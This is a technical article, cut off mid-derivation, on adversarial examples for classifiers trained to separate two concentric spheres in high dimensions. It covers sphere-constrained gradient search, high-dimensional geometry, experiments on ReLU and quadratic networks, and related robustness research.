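# Adversarial examples on high-dimensional spheres: constrained gradient search and the geometry of classifier errors

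## Adversarial examples, high-dimensional spheres and the two-sphere task

An adversarial example is an input that a classifier gets wrong even though it lies close to one the classifier labels correctly. The standard illustration is a picture of a panda. In the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a neural network recognises the panda but labels it a wombat after someone adds an almost imperceptible amount of noise. Researchers have known of such errors since 2013 and are still studying them, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

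One proposed explanation is geometric. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) explores it using points on two spheres, one inside the other, in several hundred dimensions. These data are far simpler than photographs.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that maps a list of n numbers to a label. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values, so it is a point in 784-dimensional space. The closeness of two images can then be measured by Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between their values. Inputs with the same label form a region, and the surface where two regions meet is the decision boundary. An adversarial example lies just across that boundary from an input the classifier labels correctly.

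A neural network passes its input through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions to produce a probability for each label. The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the true label. A common choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability on the true label, so it is 0.01 if that probability is 99 percent and 4.6 if it is 1 percent. Training makes many small changes to the weights to lower the average loss over the training data.

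The gradient of the loss points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training takes the gradient with respect to the weights and adjusts them to lower the loss. A search for an adversarial example holds the weights fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the input, and adjusts the input to raise the loss. The search follows the loss rather than the predicted label because the label changes only at the boundary, while the loss changes smoothly and its slope usually indicates which way the boundary lies.

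Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the search to a single step. They changed every pixel by the same amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient at that pixel. With ε = 0.25 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, this step raised the error rate on handwritten digits to 89.4 percent for a type of network that otherwise misclassified about 1 percent of them.

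### Accurate models with errors next to most inputs

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a misclassified image that people could hardly tell apart from the original. Random noise is a poor way to find such images. On handwritten digits, well-chosen changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got about half of them right.

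A good network almost certainly labels a randomly drawn image correctly, yet there is another image very close to it that the network gets wrong. In 2018, researchers were still puzzled about why errors that are so rare are always close to correctly labeled images.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to linearity. Suppose the network's score is a weighted sum of the inputs, with n weights of average size m. Moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn. The change to each pixel stays at ε however many pixels there are, but the change in the score grows in proportion to n. They argue that ordinary networks behave linearly enough for many invisible changes to add up to a large change in the score. Gilmer and colleagues list other possible explanations, including the suggestion by Cisse and colleagues (2017) that the weight matrices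 of some layers have large singular values, which means those layers stretch certain directions too much.

The explanation most relevant to what follows concerns the data manifold, the set of inputs that the data distribution can produce. Most lists of 784 numbers look like television static. Those that look like digits form a thin subset, and a network learns only from examples in that subset, so perhaps nothing constrains its outputs elsewhere. *MagNet* (2017), which proposes a defence, states that normal examples lie on a manifold of much lower dimension than the whole space and that adversarial examples lie off it with high probability. Szegedy and colleagues had already described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets".

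In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) trained a PixelCNN, a model that assigns a probability to any image, on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They then attacked a separate classifier with 92 percent accuracy, changing each pixel by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The changes were barely visible, but the PixelCNN assigned systematically lower probabilities to the altered images. Song and colleagues concluded that the classifier fails mainly because these images come from a different distribution than its training data, much as a network trained on handwritten digits would struggle with photographs of house numbers.

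In the same experiment, random perturbations also pushed the images out of the training distribution but did not reduce accuracy as much, so leaving the manifold is not enough to produce an error. Song and colleagues attributed the difference to a bias that many neural networks share. It is harder to use photographs to settle whether an input *must* leave the manifold to become an adversarial example, because nobody can write down the manifold of photographs and the PixelCNN's probabilities are themselves a network's estimates. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that attackers had since defeated many of the defences that use a second statistical model to detect adversarial inputs.

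To settle the matter, we would want data whose manifold is known exactly, such as points on a sphere. Spheres in hundreds of dimensions have unintuitive properties, so we first describe some of them.

### Spheres in many dimensions

The unit sphere in n dimensions is the set of all points at distance 1 from the origin. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/n over random points on the sphere. Each coordinate averages zero, so its variance is 1/n. For large n, the distribution of any one coordinate is very nearly normal. With n = 500, the standard deviation is 1/√500, or about 0.045, so every coordinate of a typical point is small.

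If we call some direction north, a point's height above or below the equator is its coordinate in that direction, so the heights are small as well. For n = 500, about 97.5 percent of the surface lies within a height of 0.1 of the equator, and less than one part in 100,000 lies beyond 0.2. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, where n = 3, the band within 0.1 of the equator holds exactly 10 percent of the surface. The choice of north was arbitrary, so the same figures hold for any equator, and in 500 dimensions most of the surface lies near both of any two equators.

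The distance between two random points follows from this. If one of them is the north pole, the other is almost certainly near the equator, so the two directions are nearly at right angles and, by Pythagoras, the points are about √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the exact distribution of the angle θ between two random points, whose probability density is proportional to (sin θ)ⁿ⁻² in n dimensions. An angle of 80 degrees is nearly as likely as one of 90 on the globe, but about 2,000 times less likely in 500 dimensions. An angle θ corresponds to a distance of √(2 − 2 cos θ), so for n = 500 about 95 percent of pairs are between 1.35 and 1.47 apart.

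The median distance does not depend on the dimension. It is exactly r√2 on a sphere of radius r, as *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) observes, which gives 1.84 on the outer sphere of radius 1.3. The spread around the median shrinks roughly as 1/√n as the dimension n grows.

A random point on a high-dimensional sphere can be very near a large set even though it is far from nearly every individual point. On the unit sphere with n = 500, for example, a random point is about 1.41 from nearly every other point, but on average only about 0.036 from any given equator.

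### The two-sphere task

In the two-sphere task, a classifier has to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a concentric sphere of radius R = 1.3. Half of the data comes from each sphere, sampled uniformly over its surface. Gilmer and colleagues say that the choice of 1.3 was somewhat arbitrary and that they did not explore other values of R in detail.

Dividing a vector z of n independent standard normal numbers by its length ‖z‖ gives a uniformly random point on the inner sphere, and multiplying that point by R gives one on the outer sphere. This works because the density of z depends only on its length, so every direction is equally likely. Drawing each coordinate uniformly from an interval instead would favour directions that point to the corners of a cube. In 500 dimensions, ‖z‖ is about 22.4, give or take 0.7, so dividing by it is nearly the same as dividing by a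 constant. This is why a single coordinate of a point on the sphere is so close to normally distributed.

A simple rule classifies every point correctly. It computes the norm of the input, which is its distance from the origin, and answers "outer" if the norm exceeds 1.15. This threshold is halfway between the spheres, which gives the widest possible margin, 0.15 on each side. The shortest move that can make the rule misclassify a point is therefore 0.15, straight towards the other sphere. Moving a point along its own sphere never changes the answer.

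The rule takes one line of arithmetic, but it uses every coordinate. A single coordinate has a standard deviation of about 0.045 on the inner sphere and 0.058 on the outer, so the two distributions overlap almost entirely, and the best possible guess from one coordinate is right about 56 percent of the time. A flat boundary can't solve the task either, because the outer sphere surrounds the inner one. A network has to combine weak evidence from many coordinates nonlinearly. Gilmer and colleagues could design networks that can provably represent a perfect boundary.

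The main advantage of the task is that the true label of every data point is known. Any point of norm 1 belongs to the inner sphere, even if a search has moved it there, whereas deciding whether an altered photograph still shows a panda takes human judgement. All points on a given sphere are also equally probable, so an error on the sphere can't be explained by the point lying in a low-probability region. The off-manifold explanation can therbe tested with a gradient search for errors that rescales the point to its original norm after each step, so that it never leaves the sphere.

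Synthetic data has two more advantages. An experimenter can draw unlimited fresh samples to rule out a shortage of training data as the cause of an error, or create a shortage on purpose by fixing a finite training set. The experimenter can also vary the dimension, from a pair of circles at n = 2 to spaces of thousands of dimensions. However, synthetic data is less realistic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that real images do not spread uniformly over a sphere, and that results about spheres do not automatically transfer to them.

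The error set E contains all points on the data manifold that a given classifier mislabels. The error rate μ(E) is the probability that a random data point lies in E. The average distance d(E) is the mean Euclidean distance from a random data point to the nearest point of E, which is zero for points already in E. Gilmer and colleagues compute both quantities only on the inner sphere, where μ(E) is the fraction of the surface that the classifier gets wrong. These definitions apply to any classifier, regardless of how it works or how it was trained.

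A test on random samples estimates μ(E) but does not directly measure d(E), and low-dimensional intuition about how the two are related is unreliable. If the errors on the unit circle fill a single arc covering 1 percent of it, d(E) is about 1.25, more than half the diameter, so a typical point is far from any error. Image classifiers with similar error rates, however, have an error very close to almost every input. The main theoretical result of the 2018 paper is a bound on d(E) in terms of μ(E) that holds for any classifier on the sphere.

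Gilmer and his co-authors, most of them at Google Brain, released the paper in January 2018 as *Adversarial Spheres* and presented it under that title in the workshop track of that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. A later version has a more descriptive title, *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Ian Goodfellow, first author of the linearity paper, also co-wrote this one. Gilmer and his co-authors hypothesize that the errors found next to most correctly classified inputs are a natural result of the high-dimensional geometry of the data manifold.

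## How a gradient search is kept on the sphere

Random sampling alone cannot test this hypothesis, because an error that occurs once in ten billion random points is too rare to find by drawing points. Gilmer and colleagues therefore used the gradient search that rescales the point after each step, which they call a manifold attack. A more descriptive name is sphere-constrained search.

### The algorithm

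The search begins at a random data point that the network labels correctly. It records the point's norm r and then repeats four operations on the current point x:

1. Compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x.
2. Step along it to y = x + ηg, where the step size η is a small positive number.
3. Rescale y to norm r, so that the new x is r·y/‖y‖.
4. Check the network's label for the new x.

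The search uses projected gradient ascent, which takes a gradient step and then moves to the nearest point that satisfies a constraint. If the gradient step reaches y, the nearest point on the sphere lies on the line from the centre through y, so the projection only has to rescale y. Gilmer and colleagues state the goal as maximising the probability of the wrong label while keeping the norm fixed. This is the same as maximising the loss on the true label, because there are only two labels and their probabilities add up to 1.

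A search that stops at the first wrong label finds an error near its starting point. Gilmer and colleagues estimated d(E) by averaging the distances to such errors, using 100 random starting points and 1000 steps of size 0.01. If the search instead continues until the loss stops rising, it finds what they call a worst-case example, which may be far from the starting point.

### What rescaling does to a gradient step

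The gradient at x usually points partly towards or away from the centre and partly along the surface. Its radial part is cx, where c = (x·g)/r² and the dot stands for the sum of the products of the coordinates. Subtracting this leaves the tangential part, s = g − cx, which is perpendicular to x. The step then reads

y = x + ηg = (1 + ηc)x + ηs.

Rescaling preserves only the direction of y, so first dividing y by 1 + ηc, which is positive for small steps, does not change the new point. This point is therefore the same one that a purely tangential step x + η′s would give after rescaling, with η′ = η/(1 + ηc). The radial part changes only the length of the step along the surface, by an amount of order η². To first order in η, the new point is x + ηs.

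For example, if x = (1, 0) and the gradient is the unit vector (0.6, 0.8), its radial component is 0.6 and its tangential component is 0.8. With η = 0.01, the step leads to (1.006, 0.008), which has norm 1.00603. Rescaling gives (0.99997, 0.00795), so the outward push of 0.006 affects the result only by reducing the sideways movement from 0.008 to 0.00795. Two coordinates are enough in any dimension because the old point, the gradient and the new point all lie in one plane through the centre.

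If the gradient is purely radial, the search does not move. The ideal rule for the two-sphere task has a radial gradient everywhere because its score depends only on the norm, so a sphere-constrained search on that rule never leaves its starting point. This is the correct result, since the rule makes no errors. On a trained network, the search stops where the loss has no slope along the surface. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) describes the same stopping condition for ordinary attacks that have reached the edge of their permitted region.

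Riemannian gradient ascent is gradient ascent along a curved surface. It steps in the direction of the tangential part of the gradient, then uses a rule called a retraction to return from the flat tangent plane to the surface. Tokarchuk, Bakker and Niculae (2025), in *Keep your distance*, give two retractions for the unit sphere. The exponential map follows a great circle for exactly the length of the step. Normalisation, the rescaling described above, is slightly faster to compute and turns the point through an angle equal to the arctangent of the step length. For a tangential step of 0.01, that angle is 0.0099997 radians, so over 1000 steps normalisation falls short of the exponential map by about 0.0003 radians. The difference is this small because the two retractions agree to second order, as *Convergence Analysis of Riemannian Stochastic Approximation Schemes* (2020) proves.

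Tokarchuk and colleagues object to the shortcut of stepping along the full gradient and then projecting, without first removing the radial part. The usual theory of projected gradients assumes a convex set, and a sphere is not convex. The projection is undefined at the centre, and near the centre a tiny change in y can move the projected point to the opposite side of the sphere. In their experiments, which spread points evenly over a sphere, the shortcut performed worse than the Riemannian method. The objection matters little for a step of length 0.01 from a point at distance 1 from the centre, because the step never comes near the centre and the factor 1 + ηc stays within 1 percent of 1.

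### Steps on a very confident network

Whether a step size of 0.01 really produces a step of length 0.01 depends on the length of the gradient, and on an accurate network the gradient of the loss is minute. The reason is in the formula for cross-entropy. A two-class network first computes a single number, the logit, and then converts it into a probability. Let z be the logit in favour of the wrong label, so that the network assigns that label the probability q = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss is −log(1 − q), which equals log(1 + eᶻ), and its derivative with respect to z is q. Hence

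gradient of the loss = q × gradient of the logit.

In 500 dimensions, Gilmer and colleagues trained a network until its average loss on fresh data was below 10⁻⁹. At such small values the loss and q are practically equal, so q is around 10⁻⁹ and z is around −21. Between the two spheres the logit must change from about −21 to about +21 over a distance of 0.3, an average slope of roughly 140. With η = 0.01, a raw step would be about 0.01 × 10⁻⁹ × 140 = 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ long, and a thousand steps would cover less than two millionths of the radius. Maximising q directly would not help, since its gradient also contains the factor q.

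Gilmer and colleagues do not say how they dealt with this. Their searches did find errors in this network, at an average distance of about 0.18, so they presumably either normalised the gradient to a fixed length before each step or climbed the logit instead of the loss. Normalisation seems more likely, because by the same estimate a raw logit step with η = 0.01 would be about 1.4 long, more than the radius of the inner sphere. With two labels and normalised steps, the search takes the same steps whether it climbs the loss or the logit, because their gradients point in the same direction.

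Attacks on image classifiers run into the same problem. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) observe that the loss often starts near zero and rises by several orders of magnitude during a search, which makes it hard to choose a step size, so they normalise the gradient. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports that the loss gradient has a length of 10⁻⁵ or less on confident predictions and up to 1 on uncertain ones, whereas the gradient of the difference between logits rarely varies by more than a factor of ten. Against one defence, attacks using the loss succeeded 8.5 percent of the time, and attacks using the logit difference succeeded more than 32 percent of the time.

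Normalisation doesn't help when the computer has rounded the gradient to exactly zero, because a zero vector has no direction. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed this on a classifier of small colour photographs. Nearly every coordinate of its loss gradient was zero, and the standard attack was ineffective. When they divided all the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the classifier's labels, the attack found many more errors.

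### How far the search can travel

On a sphere of radius r, the straight-line distance between points separated by an angle of θ radians is 2r·sin(θ/2). On the unit sphere, this distance almost equals the angle when the angle is small. For example, a distance of 0.18 corresponds to 0.1802 radians, or about 10 degrees. The difference grows with the angle, and opposite points are π ≈ 3.14 radians apart along the surface but 2 apart in a straight line. The distances in d(E) are measured in a straight line from start to finish, so a winding search path doesn't increase them.

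A normalised step of 0.01 moves a point on the unit sphere by at most about 0.01 radians. The opposite point is therefore 315 steps away, so 1000 steps are enough to reach any point on the sphere. Gilmer and colleagues also used steps of 0.001 when they compared several architectures. A thousand of those cover at most about one radian, a straight-line distance of 0.96, and nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies farther than that from the starting point.

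These figures assume that the steps run along the surface. In the two-sphere task, a good network's output has to change steeply with the norm, so much of its gradient may well be radial. If the program normalises the full gradient before the projection, the radial part uses up some of the step length and the point moves less far along the surface. Normalising only the tangential part avoids this.

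A fixed step also limits precision. The search checks for an error only at the end of each step, so it can overshoot the decision boundary by up to 0.01, about 6 percent of a distance of 0.18. Most later attacks reduce the step size during the search. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient attacks on image classifiers, and no attack that ranked first in its category used a fixed step size. Nearly all the high-ranking attacks normalised or projected the gradient.

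### What the search can establish

When a sphere-constrained search finds an error, the point is certainly misclassified, because its norm determines its true label. The search may miss a closer error in a direction that the gradient did not indicate, so each measured distance is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error. If the search succeeds from every starting point, the average measured distance is also an upper bound on d(E), apart from sampling noise. If it fails from some of them, the average over the successes may be too low, because the failed starting points may be the ones farthest from any error.

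A failed search doesn't prove that a network has no errors, as Gilmer and colleagues point out. They counted an attack on a network as a failure if none of the 100 starting points led to an error, but the search may have stopped at a local peak of the loss where the network's label is still correct, or it may have run out of steps.

No known method closes this gap efficiently for every network. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) study networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They prove that deciding whether such a network has an adversarial example within a given distance of an input is NP-complete. A proposed example is easy to check, but an algorithm that always decided quickly whether one exists would also solve thousands of other problems for which no fast method is known. Finding the nearest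 error is at least as hard, and accepting an approximate answer may not help. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shows that, when distance is the sum of absolute changes, even approximating the distance to the nearest error within a factor of roughly the logarithm of the number of neurons is intractable unless P = NP.

The hard cases in such proofs are networks constructed to encode a logic puzzle. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) proved that, under a standard assumption, no exact method is fast on all of these networks even after random noise is added to every weight. Soltanalian notes that this does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. All these theorems concern regions around an input rather than the surface of a data sphere.

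The upper bound can be quite tight in practice. Marro and Lombardi computed exact distances for small image classifiers and compared them with the best result from a pool of seven attacks, which overestimated the distance by 2 to 5 percent on average. There is no comparable evidence for a single attack with a fixed step, and in *AttackBench* no attack found the smallest known change for every image. Classifiers that threshold a quadratic polynomial are an exception to the general hardness. Marro and Lombardi cite an efficient algorithm that either finds an adversarial example for these classifiers or proves that none exists. On such a network, the sphere-constrained search amounts to power iteration, a standard method for finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix.

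### Data spheres and perturbation spheres

Most attacks on image classifiers instead confine the altered image to a ball of radius ε around the original and project it back whenever a step leaves the ball. This limits the size of the change but allows the image to leave the data manifold. The sphere-constrained search can go any distance as long as it stays on the manifold, so one has to measure afterwards whether the error it found is close enough to the original to count as an adversarial example.

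The choice matters in the two-sphere task. A ball of radius 0.3 around a point on the inner sphere just touches the outer sphere. A search inside that ball could change the network's answer to "outer" by moving straight to the outer sphere, where "outer" is correct. On the way, it would pass through points that have no true label.

Some attacks use a different sphere, centred on the original input x₀. The attack by Rony and colleagues adds a normalised gradient step to the perturbation δ and then rescales δ to length ε, giving the altered image x₀ + ε·δ/‖δ‖. If the classifier mislabels this image, the attack reduces ε by a fixed percentage; otherwise, it increases ε. The search therefore crosses the decision boundary repeatedly as it closes in on an error near x₀. On both image collections tested in *AttackBench*, the attack ranked first among those that minimise Euclidean distance.

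The method of Rony and colleagues is similar in code to the sphere-constrained search of Gilmer and colleagues, since both rescale a vector after each gradient step. Gilmer and colleagues rescale the point itself, which keeps it in the data distribution. Rony and colleagues rescale the perturbation, which fixes the distance from the original image but would not keep a point on the inner sphere. In 500 dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to x₀, so a random perturbation of length 0.18 gives a norm of about √(1 + 0.18²) ≈ 1.016 instead of 1.

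Some recent work blurs this difference. *Riemannian Dueling Optimization* (Ren, Roy and Ma, 2026) justifies attacking a classifier over a sphere partly on the grounds that natural images lie near a low-dimensional manifold. But the sphere in its formula contains the perturbations, so the altered image need not stay near that manifold. *Federated Learning on Riemannian Manifolds* (2025) gives the same motivation, and its constraint also controls only the distance from the original image.

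The manifold of photographs is unknown, so *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) approximates it in two ways, by searching over the inputs of a network that generates images and by restricting changes to a subspace computed from the data. Whether an error found this way lies on the true manifold depends on how good the approximation is.

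## Experiments: errors found in accurate ReLU networks

For their main experiment, Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on the two-sphere task in 500 dimensions. The network has two hidden layers of 1000 ReLU units, a single output and about 1.5 million weights. Both hidden layers use batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and spread within every batch of training points. They minimised the cross-entropy using Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, with a learning rate of 0.0001. They trained for one million steps, each on 50 new points, for a total of 50 million.

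The finished network labelled 10 million random points from each sphere without error. This test can only put an upper limit on the error rate. If the network mislabelled a fraction p of the inner sphere, 10 million random points would miss every error with probability (1 − p)^10,000,000, which falls to 5 percent at p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷. We can therefore be 95 percent confident that μ(E) is below about 3 in 10 million. Gilmer and colleagues put the error rate at less than 1 in 10 million, which is a slightly stronger claim than the test supports, because a network with exactly that error rate would still label all 20 million points correctly about 14 percent of the time.

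The sphere-constrained search found errors anyway. On the inner sphere, their mean distance from the random starting points was 0.18. Two random points on that sphere are typically 1.41 apart, and the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. Even the 25 million or so training points on the inner sphere hardly fill it, since the nearest one to a new random point is usually about 1.2 away. (This is why Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, call the spheres "under-sampled", an objection that later experiments address.)

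The search finds errors because it follows the gradient. By symmetry, moving a uniformly random point by 0.18 in a random direction along the sphere produces another uniformly random point. Such a move lands on an error no more often than a fresh sample does, which is at most about 3 times in 10 million.

### How small is 0.18?

An adversarial change to a photograph counts as small if people can't see it, but there is no similar test for points in 500 dimensions. A change of 0.18 is small only compared with the typical distances between data points. It is larger than the perfect rule's margin of 0.15, which is another natural measure. The changed point is certain to be an error only because the search keeps the norm fixed.

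Gilmer and colleagues also searched without this constraint for the nearest point between the two spheres that the network labels "outer". On average, it was about 0.08 from the starting point and had a norm of about 1.07. The task gives these points no label, but the perfect rule, with its threshold at 1.15, would label them "inner". The learned boundary is therefore about half as far from the starting point as the perfect rule's boundary. The nearest errors on the sphere are more than twice as far away as these points.

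The errors in the 2018 paper come from the boundary that the network learned, since the perfect rule makes no errors on either sphere. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) is therefore wrong to say that the 2018 paper showed that adversarial examples exist on the spheres "even for an optimal classifier".

### Slices through 500 dimensions

To see what that boundary looks like, Gilmer and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices through the centre of the spheres. For each slice, they chose two perpendicular unit vectors u and v and coloured each point au + bv according to the network's label. The spheres appear as circles of radius 1 and 1.3.

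When both directions are random, the learned boundary is almost a perfect circle midway between the circles where the plane cuts the two spheres, although the training data contained no points between the spheres. This adds little to the earlier test, which found no errors at random points, because every point on a circle in a random plane is a uniformly random point of its sphere.

However, when one of the directions points to a worst-case example, an error found by running the search until the loss stops rising, the boundary is badly warped along that direction. The network confidently labels some points of norm greater than 2 as "inner". In a plane spanned by two worst-case examples, it mislabels the entire circle where the plane meets the outer sphere.

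A network with an error rate this low can still get a whole circle wrong, because a circle is only a curve on a 499-dimensional surface and has no area. The network's output is continuous, so the errors must also fill some band around the circle, but in high dimensions even a very wide band covers almost none of the sphere. The probability that a random direction lies within an angle β of a given plane through the centre is exactly (sin β)ⁿ⁻². A band reaching 45 degrees either side of the equator covers 71 percent of an ordinary globe, where n = 3, but a band of the same width covers only about one part in 10⁷⁵ of the sphere when n = 500.

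A band reaching 75 degrees from the circle would cover only about 3 in 100 million points, too few for the random test to find reliably. But a typical point lies about 87 degrees from the plane, so it is only 12 degrees from the edge of this band. On the inner sphere, a distance of 0.18 corresponds to about 10 degrees. The real error region need not have such a regular shape, but the example shows that a region can cover a tiny fraction of the sphere, extend across most of the angles between a plane and its perpendicular directions, and come close to nearly every point.

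Gilmer and colleagues also tested points off the spheres, drawing 10,000 random points at each of many norms and labeling them by the threshold of 1.15. Accuracy rose quickly on either side of the threshold, and far enough away no random point was misclassified. The search still found errors at norms as low as 0.6 and as high as 2.4.

The network may be too small to represent the right boundary. A ReLU network's boundary consists of flat pieces, so it can only approximate a sphere, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that the number of pieces needed to closely separate two spheres grows exponentially with n. They compare the area of a boundary around the inner sphere, which is at least that sphere's area, with the area of a flat piece that fits between the spheres, which has a radius of at most √(1.3² − 1²) ≈ 0.83. For n = 500, the boundary needs at least about 10⁴² pieces.

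A single layer of 1000 ReLU units can divide 500-dimensional space into about 10³⁰⁰ regions, each of which can contribute a piece, so needing that many pieces doesn't rule out a perfect network of this size. It does suggest why training might not find one, since 1.5 million weights can't adjust so many pieces independently.

### From 10 to 500 dimensions

Gilmer and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on a pair of circles (n = 2), using only 100 points. They then checked its labels on a dense set of points covering the plane. Unlike the high-dimensional networks, it made no errors on either circle.

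They also varied the dimension n from 10 to 100, running the search from 100 starting points on each network. Below n = 100, the searches found no errors. At n = 100 they found errors, and the average distance to them levelled off near 0.7 as training continued. At n = 500 it levelled off near 0.18, even when the average loss on fresh data had fallen below one billionth. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that about 60 was the highest dimension in which they could train a ReLU network without findable errors, so the threshold probably depends on the training run.

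An error 0.7 away is hardly an adversarial example, since 0.7 is half the typical distance between two points, or about 41 degrees around the sphere. Close errors seem to emerge gradually as the dimension grows. Going from 100 to 500 dimensions reduces the standard deviation of each coordinate by a factor of √5 ≈ 2.2, but the distance fell almost fourfold, so smaller coordinates can't explain the whole change. The rest probably reflects a difference in error rates, which were too small to measure directly.

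A network can have an average loss below 10⁻⁹ and still make errors. Each error adds at least log 2 ≈ 0.69 to the total loss, so a true average below 10⁻⁹ would limit the error rate to about 1.4 in a billion, which still allows many errors on a continuous surface. The measured average is weaker evidence than the true average would be, because a sample with no errors only measures the network's confidence on points it classifies correctly.

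The failures to find errors below n = 100 are also weaker evidence than they look, because a search can stall when the computer rounds the gradient to zero. In *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, Bekasov and Murray (2018) avoided this by using gradient ascent on the logit in a sphere-constrained search on a simpler 500-dimensional model. Gilmer and colleagues' program probably handled this too, since it found errors at n = 500, but only the two-dimensional case has a check that doesn't rely on gradients.

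### Must adversarial examples leave the data manifold?

This experiment refutes the claim that all adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017), Feinman and colleagues explicitly based their detection method on this claim. Their intuition was that a change with no meaning to a human must push an image off the manifold. A detector that looks for improbable inputs cannot find adversarial examples on the sphere, because all points there are equally probable.

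The sphere is a counterexample to the claim that adversarial examples always lie off the data manifold, but it doesn't show where the adversarial examples of photographs lie. It is an unusual manifold because it has only one dimension fewer than the space around it, so only one line through each point, the radial one, is perpendicular to it. Photographs probably have far more perpendicular directions. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell studied the effect of the number of these directions, called the codimension, by placing two densely sampled circles, of radius 1 and 3, in spaces with up to 500 extra dimensions. Their networks became steadily less robust as the codimension grew. At a codimension of 500, 93 percent of the adversarial changes from a single gradient step were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circles. Adversarial examples can therefore exist off a manifold even when the classifier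 makes no errors on it.

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) generated artificial images of letters from 1000 fonts using known transformations, so they could compute how far an altered image was from the manifold. Ordinary adversarial examples left the manifold almost perpendicularly. There were also errors on the manifold, as on the spheres, but they were significantly harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples.

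The strongest contrast comes from *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022). They trained a network on 66 million computer-generated drawings of curves to decide whether each curve crosses itself. An attack that could change any pixel reduced accuracy from 98.75 percent to 12.86 percent with changes that were very hard to see. When they restricted the search to the generator's own inputs, so that every altered image was another possible drawing, the most effective attack reduced accuracy only to 94.8 percent. The remaining errors tended to be hard cases near the true boundary between crossing and not crossing.

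Every point on the spheres is equally far from the other class and none is harder than another, so the errors there can't be explained by some points being harder. Restricting the search to the manifold removed most of the vulnerability for the drawings, but errors remained close to typical points on the 500-dimensional spheres. The evidence from images is also mixed. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* reports higher success rates for its on-manifold attacks than for ordinary ones, though its manifolds are approximations.

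### One gap, one loss and small networks

The experiment covers only one pair of radii. A wider gap would presumably make the task easier, but we can't tell from the results at R = 1.3 how quickly the errors would recede. The experiment also uses only one loss, cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the network becomes more confident on points it already classifies correctly. Errors that almost never occur barely change the average loss, so a loss that penalised the worst point might produce a different boundary. The networks are also small by modern standards. The largest of the three architectures that Gilmer and colleagues compared with their theoretical bound has eight hidden layers and about 29 million parameters.

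Batch normalisation may also contribute to these errors. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) tested the same architecture on the two-circle version of the task, with 500 training points. Without batch normalisation, the network reached zero training error at learning rates up to 0.1. With it, training failed at 0.01, and the network was less robust. Gilmer and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001, so their training was stable, but batch normalisation may have made their network more vulnerable. It can't be the only cause of errors on the spheres, because Bekasov and Murray also found errors in a simpler model with no hidden layers to normalise. After training on 1000 points, that model made no errors on 100,000 random test points, but their search found points on the spheres that it mislabelled with more than 99 percent confidence.

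## Exact calculation: a quadratic network whose errors can be counted

The boundary of the ReLU network has too many flat pieces to write down, so Gilmer and colleagues could study it only with random samples and gradient searches. They therefore also trained a simpler network, which they call the quadratic network. A short calculation turns its weights into n numbers, from which we can work out whether the network makes any errors, where they are and roughly how common they are.

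### From weights to an ellipsoid

The quadratic network has one hidden layer. Each of its h hidden units computes a weighted sum of the n inputs and squares it. The output unit adds up the squares, multiplies the total by a number w and adds a number b. If each row of a matrix W holds the weights of one hidden unit, the logit in favour of "outer" is

logit = w‖Wx‖² + b.

With h = 1000 and n = 500, training sets hn + 2 = 500,002 parameters, most of which are redundant.

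The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a product UΣVᵀ. Applied to an input x, the factor Vᵀ rotates it (possibly with a reflection), Σ multiplies each coordinate by a number sᵢ ≥ 0, and U rotates the result without changing its length. If z = Vᵀx is the rotated input, then ‖Wx‖² = Σ sᵢ²zᵢ². The decision boundary is where the logit is zero. Setting w Σ sᵢ²zᵢ² + b = 0 and dividing by −b gives

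Σ αᵢzᵢ² = 1, where αᵢ = wsᵢ²/(−b).

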